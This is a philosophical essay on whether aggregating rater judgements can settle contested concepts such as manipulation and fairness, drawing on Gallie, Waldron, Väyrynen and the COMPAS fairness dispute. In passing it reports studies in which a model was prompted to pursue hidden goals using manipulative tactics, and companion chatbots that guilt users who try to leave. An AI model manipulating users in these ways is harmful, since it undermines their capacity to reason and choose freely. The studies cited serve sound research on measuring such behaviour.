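# Can aggregated rater judgements fix the boundaries of essentially contested concepts?

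## What it means to fix a concept's boundary by asking raters

Developers of AI systems have to say which outputs count as harmful, unfair or manipulative, and they usually find out by asking people. Researchers show raters examples, ask whether the word applies, and combine the answers into a label, which then serves as the correct answer for training or testing models. This works well where nearly everyone gives the same answer, such as whether a photograph contains a bird, but it is much less clear what it achieves with a word like "manipulative". The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that some concepts are essentially contested, meaning that their proper use involves endless but reasoned dispute about what their proper use is. If manipulation is one of them, people who disagree about an example may all be competent, attentive and well informed, so combining their answers has to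 do more than average out mistakes.

The extension of a concept is the set of cases it applies to, and the concept's boundary separates those cases from all others. The extension of "bird" includes penguins but not bats. Fixing the boundary of "manipulative" would mean settling, for any message an AI system might send, whether the message counts as manipulative.

### Why developers want a yes or a no

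*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) notes that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have all mentioned manipulation, or something close to it, in documents they publish alongside their models. The study, from Google DeepMind, sets out the methods behind the manipulation results in Gemini 3 Pro's model card, a public summary of the model's properties and test results. The law gives another reason to define manipulation. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits systems that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm, and anyone applying the rule has to decide whether a given system does so.

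Measurement needs a yes or a no for the more mundane reason that it involves counting. Akbulut and colleagues had people talk with a model that was pursuing a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. Some versions of the model had instructions to use particular manipulative tactics, and others had only the goal. In the conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the first group's responses contained at least one of eight tactics on the researchers' list, compared with 8.8% of the second group's. To calculate these percentages, someone or something had to judge whether each response contained a listed tactic.

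Training has the same requirement. In *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) attributes much progress in language technology to fine-tuning, which means taking a large model that has already learned from general text and adjusting it on a smaller set of labelled examples. The adjustment moves the model's answer towards the label, so each example needs a label, and standard practice supplies exactly one "gold" label.

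### From items to labels

Someone first has to choose the items, the pieces of text or behaviour that raters will judge. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion apps, chatbots marketed as friends or partners, respond when a user says goodbye. They had a language model play the user for four exchanges, sent a farewell, and saved the app's reply, 200 times for each of six apps. They classed 37.4% of the replies from five of the apps as manipulative. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, and including its 200 replies lowers the share to about 31%, even though the meaning of "manipulative" stays the same.

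Raters also need instructions, which often set much of the boundary in advance. *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026) gave five people a written definition of harmful content, with examples on both sides. The definition covered threats and hate speech, but also persistent changes of topic that keep others from a meaningful discussion. A rater who would never have called topic-changing harmful should still mark it as harmful under this definition, so the answer records whether the comment fits the definition rather than where the rater would have drawn the line. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) makes this dependence explicit by having five annotators label every input three times, each time under a different stated criterion.

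Two reasonable definitions can classify the same case differently. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or degrades a person's capacity to reason, and regard it as harmful in itself, even when it fails. The AI Act's prohibition depends on harmful results. If a user laughs off an attempt to frighten them into a purchase, the attempt is still manipulation under the first definition but may well be lawful under the second.

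A rater is any person or model that answers the question of whether a concept applies to an item. Human raters vary by project. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) hired 247 through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for South Asian languages, used eighteen bilingual annotators. For the companion apps, two authors did the coding themselves. Language models now also do much of this work, either as judges or as simulated raters. A judge receives a definition and gives a verdict on the item; *IndicSafe* used GPT-4o this way and wrote the human guidelines to mirror the model's prompt. A simulated rater is prompted or trained to answer as a given person or group would.

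Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, studied this second role, and their set-up shows how the question changes. They compared it with direct annotation, in which members of a group answer for themselves ("Do you find this comment toxic?"). The model, or a person doing the same job, had instead to estimate what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find the comment toxic. Both procedures aim at one quantity:

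$$f^*(x,g)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim P_g}[Y_h(x)]$$

Here $x$ is the item, $g$ the group, $P_g$ the distribution of people in that group, and $Y_h(x)$ the judgement that a randomly drawn member $h$ would give, on a scale from 0 to 1. With yes-or-no answers, $f^*$ is the share of the group that would say yes. The group is the reference population, meaning the people whose judgements the researcher wants the aggregate to represent. The formula cannot be written without naming a reference population. Many labelling projects never name one, so readers have to guess whether five student raters represent students, users of the product, or everybody who speaks the language.

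The answer format matters too. *IndicSafe* offered four labels: safe, unsafe, refusal and ambiguous. *CogManip* (2026), a test for manipulation in longer conversations, had people and a model judge score 1,680 dialogues. The judge's scores were mostly between 20 and 40, while some people's ranged from 0 to 120. To make the scores comparable, the researchers rescaled each person's scores to the same average and spread. This removes irrelevant differences in how people use a scale, but it also removes the difference between someone who sees manipulation everywhere and someone who rarely sees it, which is a disagreement about the boundary. After rescaling, the correlation between people and judge was 0.459. *CogManip* presents this as strong evidence of consistency, which seems generous, since a correlation of that size leaves roughly four fifths of the variation in the human scores unaccounted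 for.

Rater agreement varies widely. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, pairs of raters answering yes-or-no questions about how one AI agent had influenced another gave the same answer 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for chance agreement, is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa here was 0.27, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about 56% of the time. By contrast, the two coders of the companion-app replies scored 0.91 or higher for every app on a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha. They were co-authors who had worked out the categories together. High agreement between such coders is good evidence that they are using the scheme consistently, but fairly weak evidence that outsiders would accept it.

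### Combining the answers and using the result

Suppose five raters judge a message and three say that it is manipulative. The majority label is "manipulative", and the label distribution, the share of raters who gave each answer, is 60% yes and 40% no. Plank argues for keeping the distribution because variation among raters often reflects real ambiguity or several defensible answers, which a single label leaves out. She also found that the most common practice was still to use the majority vote or some statistical refinement of it.

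Every aggregation rule needs a policy for unclear cases. *IndicSafe* had a senior reviewer settle the final labels. The content-moderation study with three criteria dropped an item from its majority comparison whenever the majority answer was "uncertain" or no answer came out ahead. *CLAIM* (2025), which asked annotators whether courtroom dialogues were manipulative, tried to keep only dialogues with a majority consensus, on the ground that manipulation is by nature subjective. These policies are sensible ways to get a clean dataset, but they also remove items near the boundary and those on which people understand the concept differently, so a model can appear to perform very well on the remaining items.

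The DeepMind study gives an idea of the size of this effect. Akbulut and colleagues tested their model judge on two sets of responses. The first contained clear positive and negative examples of each tactic, with labels from outside academics, and the judge was right 94.8% of the time. The second contained responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, many of them edge cases. The judge's accuracy on this set, measured against the verdicts of two people per response, was 57.3%, where tossing a coin would give 50%. The researchers attribute the gap partly to the tactics being open to interpretation. On a small sample of these harder cases, experts agreed more with the judge than with lay raters, which the researchers take as a sign that the judge has a more stable grasp of the tactics. This evidence is weak, because alpha was 0.15 between experts and judge and −0.046 between experts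 and lay raters, so even the higher figure is not far above chance. The 30.3% and 8.8% reported for Gemini came from a judge of this kind, so they are only as reliable as its verdicts on any edge cases in those conversations.

### An invented example: the shopping assistant

Low agreement can result from tired raters or a badly worded question, but careful raters who understand both the question and the item can also disagree. For example, an online shop's AI assistant might influence customers in four ways. It picks colours and music that keep people browsing (item 1). It flatters customers insincerely, telling one with ordinary taste that her taste is exceptional (item 2). When someone tries to leave, it sends messages that are true but meant to cause guilt, such as that the small workshop behind a product badly needs the sale (item 3). Sometimes it flatters a customer and then sends her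 the guilt message (item 4).

Three hypothetical groups of raters judge the items. Group A calls an influence manipulative if it bypasses reasoning. Group B requires that it produce a false belief. Group C requires pressure, meaning that refusing leaves the customer worse off in some way.

| What the assistant does | Group A: bypasses reasoning | Group B: creates a false belief | Group C: applies pressure |
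|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Colours and music that prolong browsing | Yes | No | No |
| 2. Insincere flattery | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3. True but guilt-inducing messages at exit | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4. Flattery and guilt together | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All the raters in the table have read the items correctly, and each group applies its own criterion consistently. If the groups are equally large, a majority vote labels items 2, 3 and 4 manipulative and item 1 not manipulative, but a different mix of groups could change these labels.

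The criteria are simplified versions of real ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most theories of manipulation into three rough families, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Philosophers are mostly less rigid than the invented groups. Many who favour the trickery view include inducing inappropriate emotions as well as false beliefs, so they could say yes to item 3 if the guilt was unwarranted. Most who write about pressure claim only that it is enough to make an influence manipulative, so they can accept that flattery manipulates in some other way. Group A can include item 3 only by reading "bypass" loosely, since people generally notice a guilt trip and think about it. But dressing up for a job interview might then count as manipulation too.

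The items have real counterparts. Item 1 resembles the case of the cafeteria manager who puts healthy food at eye level, on which philosophers have reached no consensus. Item 3 resembles replies De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps, where a typical response to a goodbye was "You're leaving already?" Their coding scheme also counted replies that hint at something interesting, such as one last thing the chatbot has to say. Groups B and C would probably not count those replies, since they need not involve a falsehood or a penalty for leaving.

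### Measuring opinion and settling the extension

If the shop hires five raters and takes their majority answer on item 3, one question is whether the result reports opinion accurately. If 60% of the shop's customers would call the guilt messages manipulative, five customers drawn at random will still return a majority of "no" about 32% of the time. More raters, clearer wording and a sample that resembles the customers would all help. These are measurement problems, and the formula from Amin and colleagues defines the right answer as the share of the reference population that would say yes.

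But suppose the shop asks every customer, everyone understands the question, and nobody clicks the wrong button, so the count is exact. A customer from Group B can accept the count and still deny that the guilt messages are manipulative, on the grounds that everything in them is true. Whether she is mistaken depends on whether what people think settles what falls under the concept, and improving the survey won't settle that. Researchers tend to assume an answer without arguing for it. *Inter-Agent Influence* attributes part of the mismatch between its raters and its automated scorer to "annotator error", which assumes that there was a correct answer. Amin and colleagues start from the view that subjective judgements have no objective ground truth, so they treat the group's average as the thing to estimate. Whether an aggregate accurately represents what the reference population thinks is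 therefore a separate question from whether what that population thinks determines the concept's extension.

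## What makes a concept essentially contested

The customer from Group B, who accepts the count and still rejects the label, may just be stubborn, but Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, tried to explain how someone in her position could be reasonable. He began with disagreements about a picture. If one person says it was painted in oils and another says tempera, they agree on what both words mean, so at least one of them is wrong about the picture. But if one calls it a work of art and the other refuses to, they may know all the same facts about it and disagree about what deserves to be called a work of art.

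Gallie was puzzled that such disputes continue even after they have been explained. Critics from different schools use "work of art" for different purposes. After someone points this out, each school could keep its own sense and stop arguing, but each still insists that its own use is the correct one, or at least the primary one, and offers evidence for this. People tend to attribute such quarrels to clashing interests or tastes, and to treat the arguments as rationalisations. Gallie accepted that this is sometimes right, but he wanted to show that in some disputes every side has respectable arguments and none has a winning one.

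### The championship

His main example is an invented sport, something like skittles, in which teams bowl at objects. Each team specialises in speed, direction, height, swerve or spin, though none can neglect the others completely, since nobody can bowl with speed alone. There are no points, official judges or seasons. To be the champions is "to have played the game best", and because play never stops, a team admired today may fall behind tomorrow.

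The supporters do the judging. Each team has a loyal core of them and wins over floating supporters by the quality of its play and, Gallie adds, by the loudness and persuasiveness of its existing fans. He calls the side with the largest and loudest following at any given time the "effective champions", and even supporters of other teams can grant it that title. They still call their own side the champions, perhaps adding "true" or "morally", and keep trying to convert the rest because they believe their team plays best, not because they want to be in the majority. They are also arguing about the standard itself, since the fans of the fast bowlers want everyone to accept that speed matters most.

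So the fans agree on how many supporters each team has, but none of them thinks this settles which team has played best. If raters are applying an essentially contested concept, a majority label is roughly like the title of effective champions, in that it shows which answer has the most support without settling whether that answer is right. Unlike the fans, though, raters usually answer without hearing each other's arguments.

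### The seven conditions

Gallie lists five conditions that define an essentially contested concept. He adds two more to distinguish such a concept from a confused one, where people use one word for several things without noticing. He applies the conditions to real concepts as well as to his sporting example, and he works out the case of democracy most fully.

| Condition | In the championship | In democracy |
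|---|---|---|
| I. Appraisive: the word credits something with a valued achievement | Calling a team the champions praises it | Calling a policy democratic usually expresses approval |
| II. Internally complex: the achievement has several parts, though people value it as a whole | Speed, direction, height, swerve and spin | Power to choose and remove governments, equal access to office, active participation |
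| III. Variously describable: people can rank the parts differently without absurdity | Some fans put speed first, others direction | Some people put elections first, others participation |
| IV. Open: new circumstances can change what counts as the achievement, and nobody can say in advance how | On a bad alley, fans may praise what speed managed against the odds | People raise or lower their targets as politics allows |
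| V. Used aggressively and defensively: each party knows that others contest its use, and has some grasp of their criteria | Fans defend their team against rivals whose appeal they can see | Movements defend their use of the word against other movements |
| VI. Exemplar: all parties accept the authority of an original case or tradition | Every team models itself on the same earlier team or line of teams | A long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality |
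| VII. Fruitful competition: the rivalry plausibly sustains or develops the exemplar's achievement | Rivalry makes each team better at its own style | Doubtful, because the rivalry may inflame conflicts between groups and nations |

He also sketches an argument that the first four conditions are all needed. Suppose a thing has several parts, and people can describe it by putting any one of them first. If they are only recording facts, preferring one order would be absurd unless some method of inquiry required it. Once the description also praises, the order matters because it guides what people admire and imitate. Everyone might still learn from experience to prefer the same order, but openness makes this unlikely, since new conditions may reveal unnoticed virtues in a style. He suspects, but does not prove, that a purely descriptive concept could never meet conditions II to IV.

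Gallie's Condition I covers words of praise, and his own examples (art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life) are all things their users admire. Pennanen, in *The Dual Character of Essentially Contested Concepts*, notes that some later writers regard this restriction as a mistake and include words of disapproval. Pennanen thinks they are right if the aim is to cover evaluative words in general, though Gallie's text doesn't support this wider version. "Harm" and "manipulation" are words of disapproval, so they can qualify only under the wider version.

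Gallie acknowledges that none of his real examples meets all seven conditions perfectly. He thinks religion comes closest. Condition VI requires a single exemplar, but art has had several independent traditions. Social justice seems to him to allow only two descriptions, one based on rewarding merit and the other on cooperation and a decent life for all who take part. He claims that the fit is good enough to explain how people argue about these concepts.

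### Error, ambiguity and vagueness

People also disagree about words for more ordinary reasons. In the quarrel over oils and tempera, someone is mistaken about the picture, and a chemist could settle it. People can also be wrong about the word. In *Law as a Second-Order Essentially Contested Concept*, the legal philosopher Wibren van der Burg (2016) imagines two people looking at a flower that one calls orange and the other yellow. They agree to ask five others. If all five say orange, the person who said yellow should revise her view of what "orange" covers. The poll settles the matter because she was confused about the word. Van der Burg calls such a concept only contingently contested.

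Essential contestedness also differs from ambiguity. Two people might argue about whether a village has a bank, one thinking of money and the other of the river. They don't actually disagree, and they will stop arguing once they notice the two meanings. Gallie does say that an essentially contested concept is initially liable to be ambiguous, because one person may apply it with one description of the achievement in mind, while others accept or reject that use with a different description in mind. But the fans in his stadium keep arguing even though they know they favour different styles.

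Waldron illustrates vagueness with colours in *Is the Rule of Law an Essentially Contested Concept (in Florida)?*. Some things are green and some are blue, with uncertain cases in between. People who are unsure whether a scarf is green or blue still agree that grass is green. When people share the criteria for a concept but disagree about cases near its edge, they have a borderline disagreement. Gallie calls contested concepts "persistently vague", but he means that a person's proper use of the word today is no sure guide to her next proper use in a new situation.

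Waldron argues that calling a concept "essentially" contested means that people dispute its core and not only its edges. If people argued only about whether Kuwait or Malaysia was a democracy, vagueness might explain the dispute. But they also argue about the United States. Some people think that if the United States isn't a democracy, nothing is. Others think it is a poor example of one because of its low turnout, judges' power to overrule legislatures, and how little real power the worst-off have. Both groups agree about the turnout figures and about what judges can do, but they hold different criteria for democracy or weigh the same criteria differently. This is called rival-conception disagreement.

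His own example is the legal fight over the Florida vote count in the 2000 presidential election, when every side claimed to stand for the rule of law. One newspaper commentator wrote that going to court was the way out of chaos through the rule of law. James Baker, speaking for the Bush campaign, said that at some point the rule of law must prevail and the lawyers must go home. The commentator saw litigation as a model of the rule of law and Baker saw it as a threat, and neither treated it as a borderline case.

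Waldron thinks that an essentially contested concept must be evaluative and complex, as Gallie said, as well as disputed at its core. He complains that lawyers have stretched the label to mean little more than a heated argument that seems unlikely to end. He searched American legal writing and found more than forty concepts that somebody had called essentially contested, including bankruptcy, motherhood and harm. Even when a concept is essentially contested, some uses of the word are wrong. For example, someone who said that democracy is a living animal would be misusing the word rather than offering a rival view of democracy.

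### Concept and conception

Americans who disagree about democracy must share some idea of it, or they would simply be using two different words that sound alike. Philosophers usually call what they share the concept, and each party's worked-out view of what it requires a conception. According to van der Burg, John Rawls introduced this distinction in *A Theory of Justice* in 1971, drawing on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who had made a similar point without using the word "conception". Ronald Dworkin then made it popular.

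Dworkin illustrated the difference between a concept and a conception with a father who tells his children not to treat others unfairly. The father has some examples in mind, but he expects the children to apply the instruction to situations he has never thought of, and he is prepared to learn from them that something he considered fair is not. He is therefore appealing to the concept of fairness. If he had told them to divide everything according to one particular theory, he would have laid down a conception, and a child who found a flaw in the theory could not depart from it and still claim to be following the instruction.

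Väyrynen, in *Essential Contestability and Evaluation*, finds at least two versions of the distinction between a concept and its conceptions. A conception may be a definition of the property, such as the proposal that being morally right simply is maximising total welfare. Or it may be an account of what makes things have the property, which leaves open what the property itself is. Both versions require deciding how much information belongs to the shared concept and how much to the competing conceptions, and philosophers disagree about that too. Whether two people share a concept at all may therefore depend on a disputed theory of concepts.

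### Are the teams playing the same game?

Gallie foresaw this difficulty and had an imaginary critic raise it. The critic suggests that one team may be trying to excel at fast bowling and another at straight bowling. Both aims are respectable, and they don't conflict. The shared belief that the teams are competing may only reflect a persistent delusion that they are all playing the same game.

His answer is Condition VI, which supposes that every team developed its style by imitating and adapting the play of one admired earlier team, and that they all still accept this exemplar as showing how to play. The earlier team bowled fast and straight and with spin, so its admirers naturally emphasise different things, and each can point to facts suggesting that it is the true heir. Condition VII then gives them a reason to go on using one word. The fast bowlers might never have become so fast if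 they hadn't been trying to win supporters from the straight bowlers, and vice versa. These conditions justify only the teams' joint use of "the champions", not any particular team's claim to be the best.

He calls this defence "conditional in the extreme". The rivalry might wreck the activity everyone was trying to preserve, or do more harm than good, for example if the players neglected their jobs or the fans formed hostile political factions. He also contrasts this rivalry with science, where hypotheses compete but researchers share general methods for choosing between them, so most theories are eventually defeated decisively.

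Later writers have mostly been unenthusiastic about both conditions. Van der Burg drops the requirement of an exemplar and holds that fruitful competition may or may not occur. He reports Waldron's suggestion that a shared problem can unify a concept, with each conception an attempt to solve it. He also mentions other possible unifiers, such as a formula that everyone accepts ("government of the people, by the people, for the people") or a common minimum such as equal votes. Simon Evnine, however, has linked contested concepts to natural-kind concepts, such as gold or water.

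Pennanen thinks the problem remains despite all this. If two groups apply a word by different criteria, they seem to have two concepts, and then they have nothing to contest. Some theories of concepts directly imply this. The logician Gottlob Frege, for example, held that a proper definition must determine, for any object, whether it falls under the concept. On his view, two people whose definitions classified some object differently would be using different concepts, and could disagree only about which to use.

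One way to test the objection is to give each side its own word. If "bank-m" means the kind with money and "bank-r" the kind beside rivers, nothing is left to argue about. In the stadium, there could be separate titles for the best fast bowlers and the best straight bowlers, and everyone might agree on who should hold them. The fans would still disagree about who had played the game best, provided they are right that there is one game. An exemplar or a shared problem has to unite the competing uses of a word in this way, and whether it does will vary from word to word. So the objection defeats some claims of essential contestedness but not others.

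People who mean different things by a word may still have something worth arguing about. Väyrynen borrows the question of whether Secretariat, a famous racehorse, was an athlete. Two people can know everything about the horse's speed and strength and still give different answers, because they disagree about which creatures deserve the recognition that the word brings. They may well mean different things by "athlete". If so, their dispute is about what the word ought to mean, and it matters if prizes or honours depend on the answer.

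### The wavering supporter

Gallie argues that some arguments about who plays best can be better than others, even if no rule can settle the question. His example is a fan of one of three teams, T1, T2 and T3, where T2's style lies halfway between the other two. The fan only slightly prefers T2, and he is more aware than most of what the other teams do well. Then T1 gives a remarkable performance, or one of its supporters makes a shrewd comment about it. The fan suddenly sees much more fully how T1 carries on what he has always admired in the exemplar, and he changes sides.

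The same performance also affects supporters who do not switch teams. Staunch supporters of T2 are a little shaken, and realise that their team must respond to keep them. Supporters of T3 take notice. All of them recognise that the performance counts in T1's favour. It has the same kind of force for everyone, but it is decisive only for someone who was already close to switching. The fan's change of mind was therefore justified, given what he knew before and his reasons for supporting T2, and was not just a psychological event that an observer might have predicted.

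This makes rationality mostly a matter of how a person changes the view she already holds, and much less of which view she ought to start with. Gallie concedes that differences of attitude lie behind the whole situation, and that only psychology or history can explain why speed appeals to one group and direction to another. He also concedes that if the fan could stay neutral indefinitely, switching would not be justified. But he thinks people can seldom stay neutral, because they have to act, and refusing to choose often means dropping out altogether.

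A critic may still object that real arguments must be capable of winning everyone over in the long run. His reply to such a critic is that this is a rather sophisticated philosophical standard, which people don't normally use when they judge whether somebody has argued well. This seems right, since a barrister can make an excellent case to a jury that remains divided.

### Holding a view that no argument can vindicate

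A further objection, which Waldron takes from the political philosopher John Gray, is that there may be something wrong with the idea of a contest that nobody can win or lose. Somebody who argues about democracy thinks that he is right and that his opponents are wrong. If he also believes that the concept is essentially contested, he seems to be saying both that his view is correct and that there is no correct view.

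Waldron replies that someone arguing over an essentially contested concept has to change what he hopes for. He can hope that his taking part will improve the argument and everyone's grasp of the ideal behind it, but he can't expect his opponents to admit that he was right all along. To philosophers who see no point in a debate without a victory, Waldron's advice is "Get over it." He adds that no one is entitled to say this without showing that the particular dispute does enrich people's understanding, since otherwise "essentially contested" becomes an excuse for ignoring criticism.

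That explains why one should bother, but it doesn't quite answer the charge of contradiction. Van der Burg comes closer with the example of two opposing lawyers, who may each sincerely believe that their own reading of a constitutional clause is the best while accepting that no argument compels everyone to agree. The objection works only if one confuses believing that a view is right with being able to prove it to everyone. Dworkin, for instance, thought that competing conceptions could coexist with one best answer to a legal question. Gallie holds that there is no general principle for deciding which use is best, but it doesn't follow that all uses are equally good, and his story about the fan would make little sense if they were.

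A person who believes that her opponents are as informed and careful as she is has some reason to be less sure of herself, but Gallie's theory gives her no way of knowing how much less. Gallie hoped that recognising a dispute as essentially contested would improve it, because each side would come to see its rivals as a permanent source of useful criticism. He also considered that people who lost hope of converting their opponents might decide to "cut the cackle" and get rid of them instead, but he thought this worry gave too much credit to people who will reason only if they expect to win. Neither outcome follows from his analysis, and he offers no evidence about which is more common.

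### Do value words have anything to do with it?

Väyrynen accepts that many words behave as conditions II to IV describe, but he denies that this has anything in particular to do with praising or blaming. He argues that words often behave this way just because they are multidimensional, meaning that several quantities or features determine whether they apply.

His main example is "painful". How painful a day was depends at least on how intense the pain was and how long it lasted. Day 1 brings a long stretch of milder pain, and Day 2 brings short bursts of severe pain. To put invented numbers on this, let Day 1 have six hours of pain at intensity 3 and Day 2 one hour at intensity 9, and let us score each day by

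$$\text{painfulness}=I^{a}\times D$$

where $I$ is the intensity, $D$ the number of hours, and $a$ a number that says how heavily intensity counts. If $a=1$, the scores are 18 and 9, so Day 1 was more painful. If $a=2$, they are 54 and 81, and Day 2 was. The order flips when $a$ is about 1.6, and neither the meaning of "painful" nor any measurement of the pain tells us which value to use. So the word is complex, people can weigh its parts differently, and new circumstances may give them reasons to change the weights.

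He argues that "painful" is not an evaluative word, even though pain is bad, because somebody who denied that pain was bad would be making a mistake about pain and need not have misunderstood the word. He also offers other cases for readers who aren't convinced. Biologists use several criteria for whether two populations belong to the same species, and the criteria sometimes conflict. Coyotes and wolves, for example, can interbreed but count as separate species. Economists define money as a medium of exchange, a unit of account and a store of value, and something may serve one of these functions well and another badly.

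He describes many of these disputes as metasemantic, meaning that they concern how a word gets its content in a particular situation. When one cook calls a curry spicy and another says it isn't, the second may be proposing a higher standard, perhaps because they are entering a contest for fiery food. People often settle such matters by negotiation, but the stakes can be high. A hospital running out of painkillers may have to decide whether a short, agonising ailment or a slightly milder chronic one counts as more painful, and someone might give extra weight to duration because chronic pain does more damage to a patient's life.

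The argument works well against its stated target, the use of essential contestedness to pick out evaluative language. It also undermines Gallie's suspicion that no purely descriptive concept would meet conditions II to IV. It is less clear whether the argument explains why these disputes are endless. The hospital dispute continues because people disagree about which patients to help first, and that is a question of value even if "painful" is not a word of praise or blame. Väyrynen allows for this, since he thinks values can influence how people fix a word's content without becoming part of its meaning. But then Gallie may be right that something evaluative sustains the most stubborn disputes, and wrong only about where to look for it. If the hospital decided that it was rationing for comfort overnight, much of the disagreement about "painful" might disappear, but people would still disagree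 about whether that was the right goal.

Väyrynen also concludes that essential contestedness may not be a single phenomenon. People who argue about what is just may be arguing about what the word should cover in their conversation, what it should mean in general, what justice is, or what makes an arrangement just. Different evidence bears on each of these questions, and calling the concept essentially contested doesn't show which one is in dispute.

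### Contested words and contested uses

Most of these arguments assume that contestedness is an intrinsic feature of certain concepts. The seven conditions don't fit this assumption very well. Van der Burg points out that only the first four concern what a concept is like, while the last three concern what people do with it. He also thinks, following Waldron, that condition V is too demanding. Many citizens in a political dispute believe that their own view of democracy is the only possible one, and it would be odd if the concept became essentially contested only when they learned otherwise.

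His solution is to call a concept essentially contestable if it meets the first four conditions, and essentially contested if people are also arguing over it. A contestable concept may go undisputed for a time because a community has reached a temporary agreement, a court has the authority to settle a legal term, or a government has made open debate impossible. Close agreement between raters at one time therefore doesn't rule out that a concept is contestable.

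*Essentially Contested Concepts* (Pennanen, 2021), a doctoral dissertation on the whole debate, argues that the contest comes from a particular way of using concepts, in which people who reasonably disagree try to persuade one another, rather than from a special structure inside the concept. This makes it easier to understand why disputes start and stop while the word stays the same, and it avoids the awkward idea that a concept has endless argument built into it.

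The later paper on dual character leaves open the choice between concept and use. In it, Pennanen again looks for structure, comparing contested concepts with what the psychologists Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman call dual character concepts. These have two sets of criteria, one descriptive and one normative, so people can judge that something is an X but not a true X, or the reverse. The fans who grant that T1 are the effective champions but insist that T2 are the true ones talk in much the same way.

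"Champions" is a good test of the two accounts, because Gallie built his example by changing an ordinary sporting title. In a normal league, the winning team is by definition the champion until the next season ends, even if it clearly won't win again. A fan who accepts the league table may still say that another team were the real champions. On the dissertation's view, he is using an uncontested word in a contestable way. Someone who thinks that contestedness belongs to concepts will say that he has switched to a different concept with the same name, but will then have to explain why the league's officials might feel that he was disagreeing with them.

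## Whether harm, fairness, manipulation and consent are essentially contested

Waldron's list of more than forty supposedly contested concepts suggests that people apply the label too easily, so harm, fairness, manipulation and consent each need checking separately. One check is to give each side of a dispute its own word, as we could for the two meanings of "bank", and see what they still disagree about. If they no longer disagree, they were confusing two concepts. If they disagree only about facts, evidence can settle the question. But if both sides still want the original word, and have reasons to, the concept looks essentially contested.

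### Fairness

Some American courts use risk scores to help decide bail, parole and sentencing. One tool, COMPAS, rates defendants from one to ten on how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score meant the same for both groups, because about the same share of high-scoring defendants in each group went on to reoffend.

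Both were right about the numbers. ProPublica wanted what statisticians call error rate balance, which means that a tool makes each kind of mistake equally often in each group. Northpointe appealed to predictive parity, which means that the high-risk label is correct equally often in each group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that COMPAS could not have had both. Her argument rests on an identity:

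$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\times(1-\text{FNR})$$

Here $p$ is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders who are labelled high-risk, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders who are not.

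The identity follows from arithmetic. The tool correctly labels a fraction $p(1-\text{FNR})$ of the group as high-risk. For each correct label there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ incorrect ones, so the product of these two quantities is the fraction of the whole group incorrectly labelled high-risk. Dividing by $1-p$ gives the fraction of non-reoffenders incorrectly labelled high-risk.

Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but the groups' base rates are 0.5 and 0.3.

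| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders with a high-risk label | 300 | 180 |
| Non-reoffenders with a high-risk label | 200 | 120 |
| PPV | 300 of 500 = 60% | 180 of 300 = 60% |
| FPR | 200 of 500 = 40% | 120 of 700 = about 17% |

Equalising the false positive rates makes the tool worse in another way. If it also labelled 40% of Group 2's non-reoffenders high-risk, that would be 280 people, and only 180 of the 460 people labelled (39%) would reoffend. If it instead lowered Group 1's false positive rate to 17% while keeping the label correct 60% of the time, it would miss about 74% of that group's reoffenders. Only equal base rates, or a high-risk label that is never wrong, would remove the conflict. In ProPublica's Florida data on 6,150 Black and white defendants, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

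Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that people who disagree about fairness metrics have different ideas of fairness, though they argue as if they only had different measures. The paper borrows a distinction from social science between a construct, which nobody can observe directly, and an operationalisation, which is a way of measuring it. Two sociologists might share an idea of socioeconomic status and disagree about whether income measures it well. If they have different ideas of socioeconomic status, there is little point in comparing their measures until each says what she is trying to measure. Among fairness metrics, predictive parity expresses the idea that a score should mean the same whoever receives it, and error rate balance expresses the idea that groups should have similar error rates. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness essentially contested, citing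 Gallie, and worry that expressing a choice between values as mathematics hides it from the people it affects.

They find the same pattern in the older debate between individual and group fairness. Individual fairness requires treating similar people similarly, while group fairness requires treating groups similarly. A system can achieve group fairness while treating some members of a group badly. Choosing individual fairness doesn't end the argument, because people also disagree about what makes two people similar.

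The identity alone does not show that Jacobs and Wallach are right. Two good things can conflict without being rival versions of the same thing, as low prices and high quality do, and someone could hold that predictive parity is about accuracy and only error rate balance is about fairness. A better test is to give the two properties separate names and see whether the dispute remains. If we call a tool "label-equal" when it has predictive parity and "error-equal" when it has error rate balance, ProPublica and Northpointe could agree that COMPAS was label-equal and not error-equal, but they would still disagree about whether it treated Black defendants fairly.

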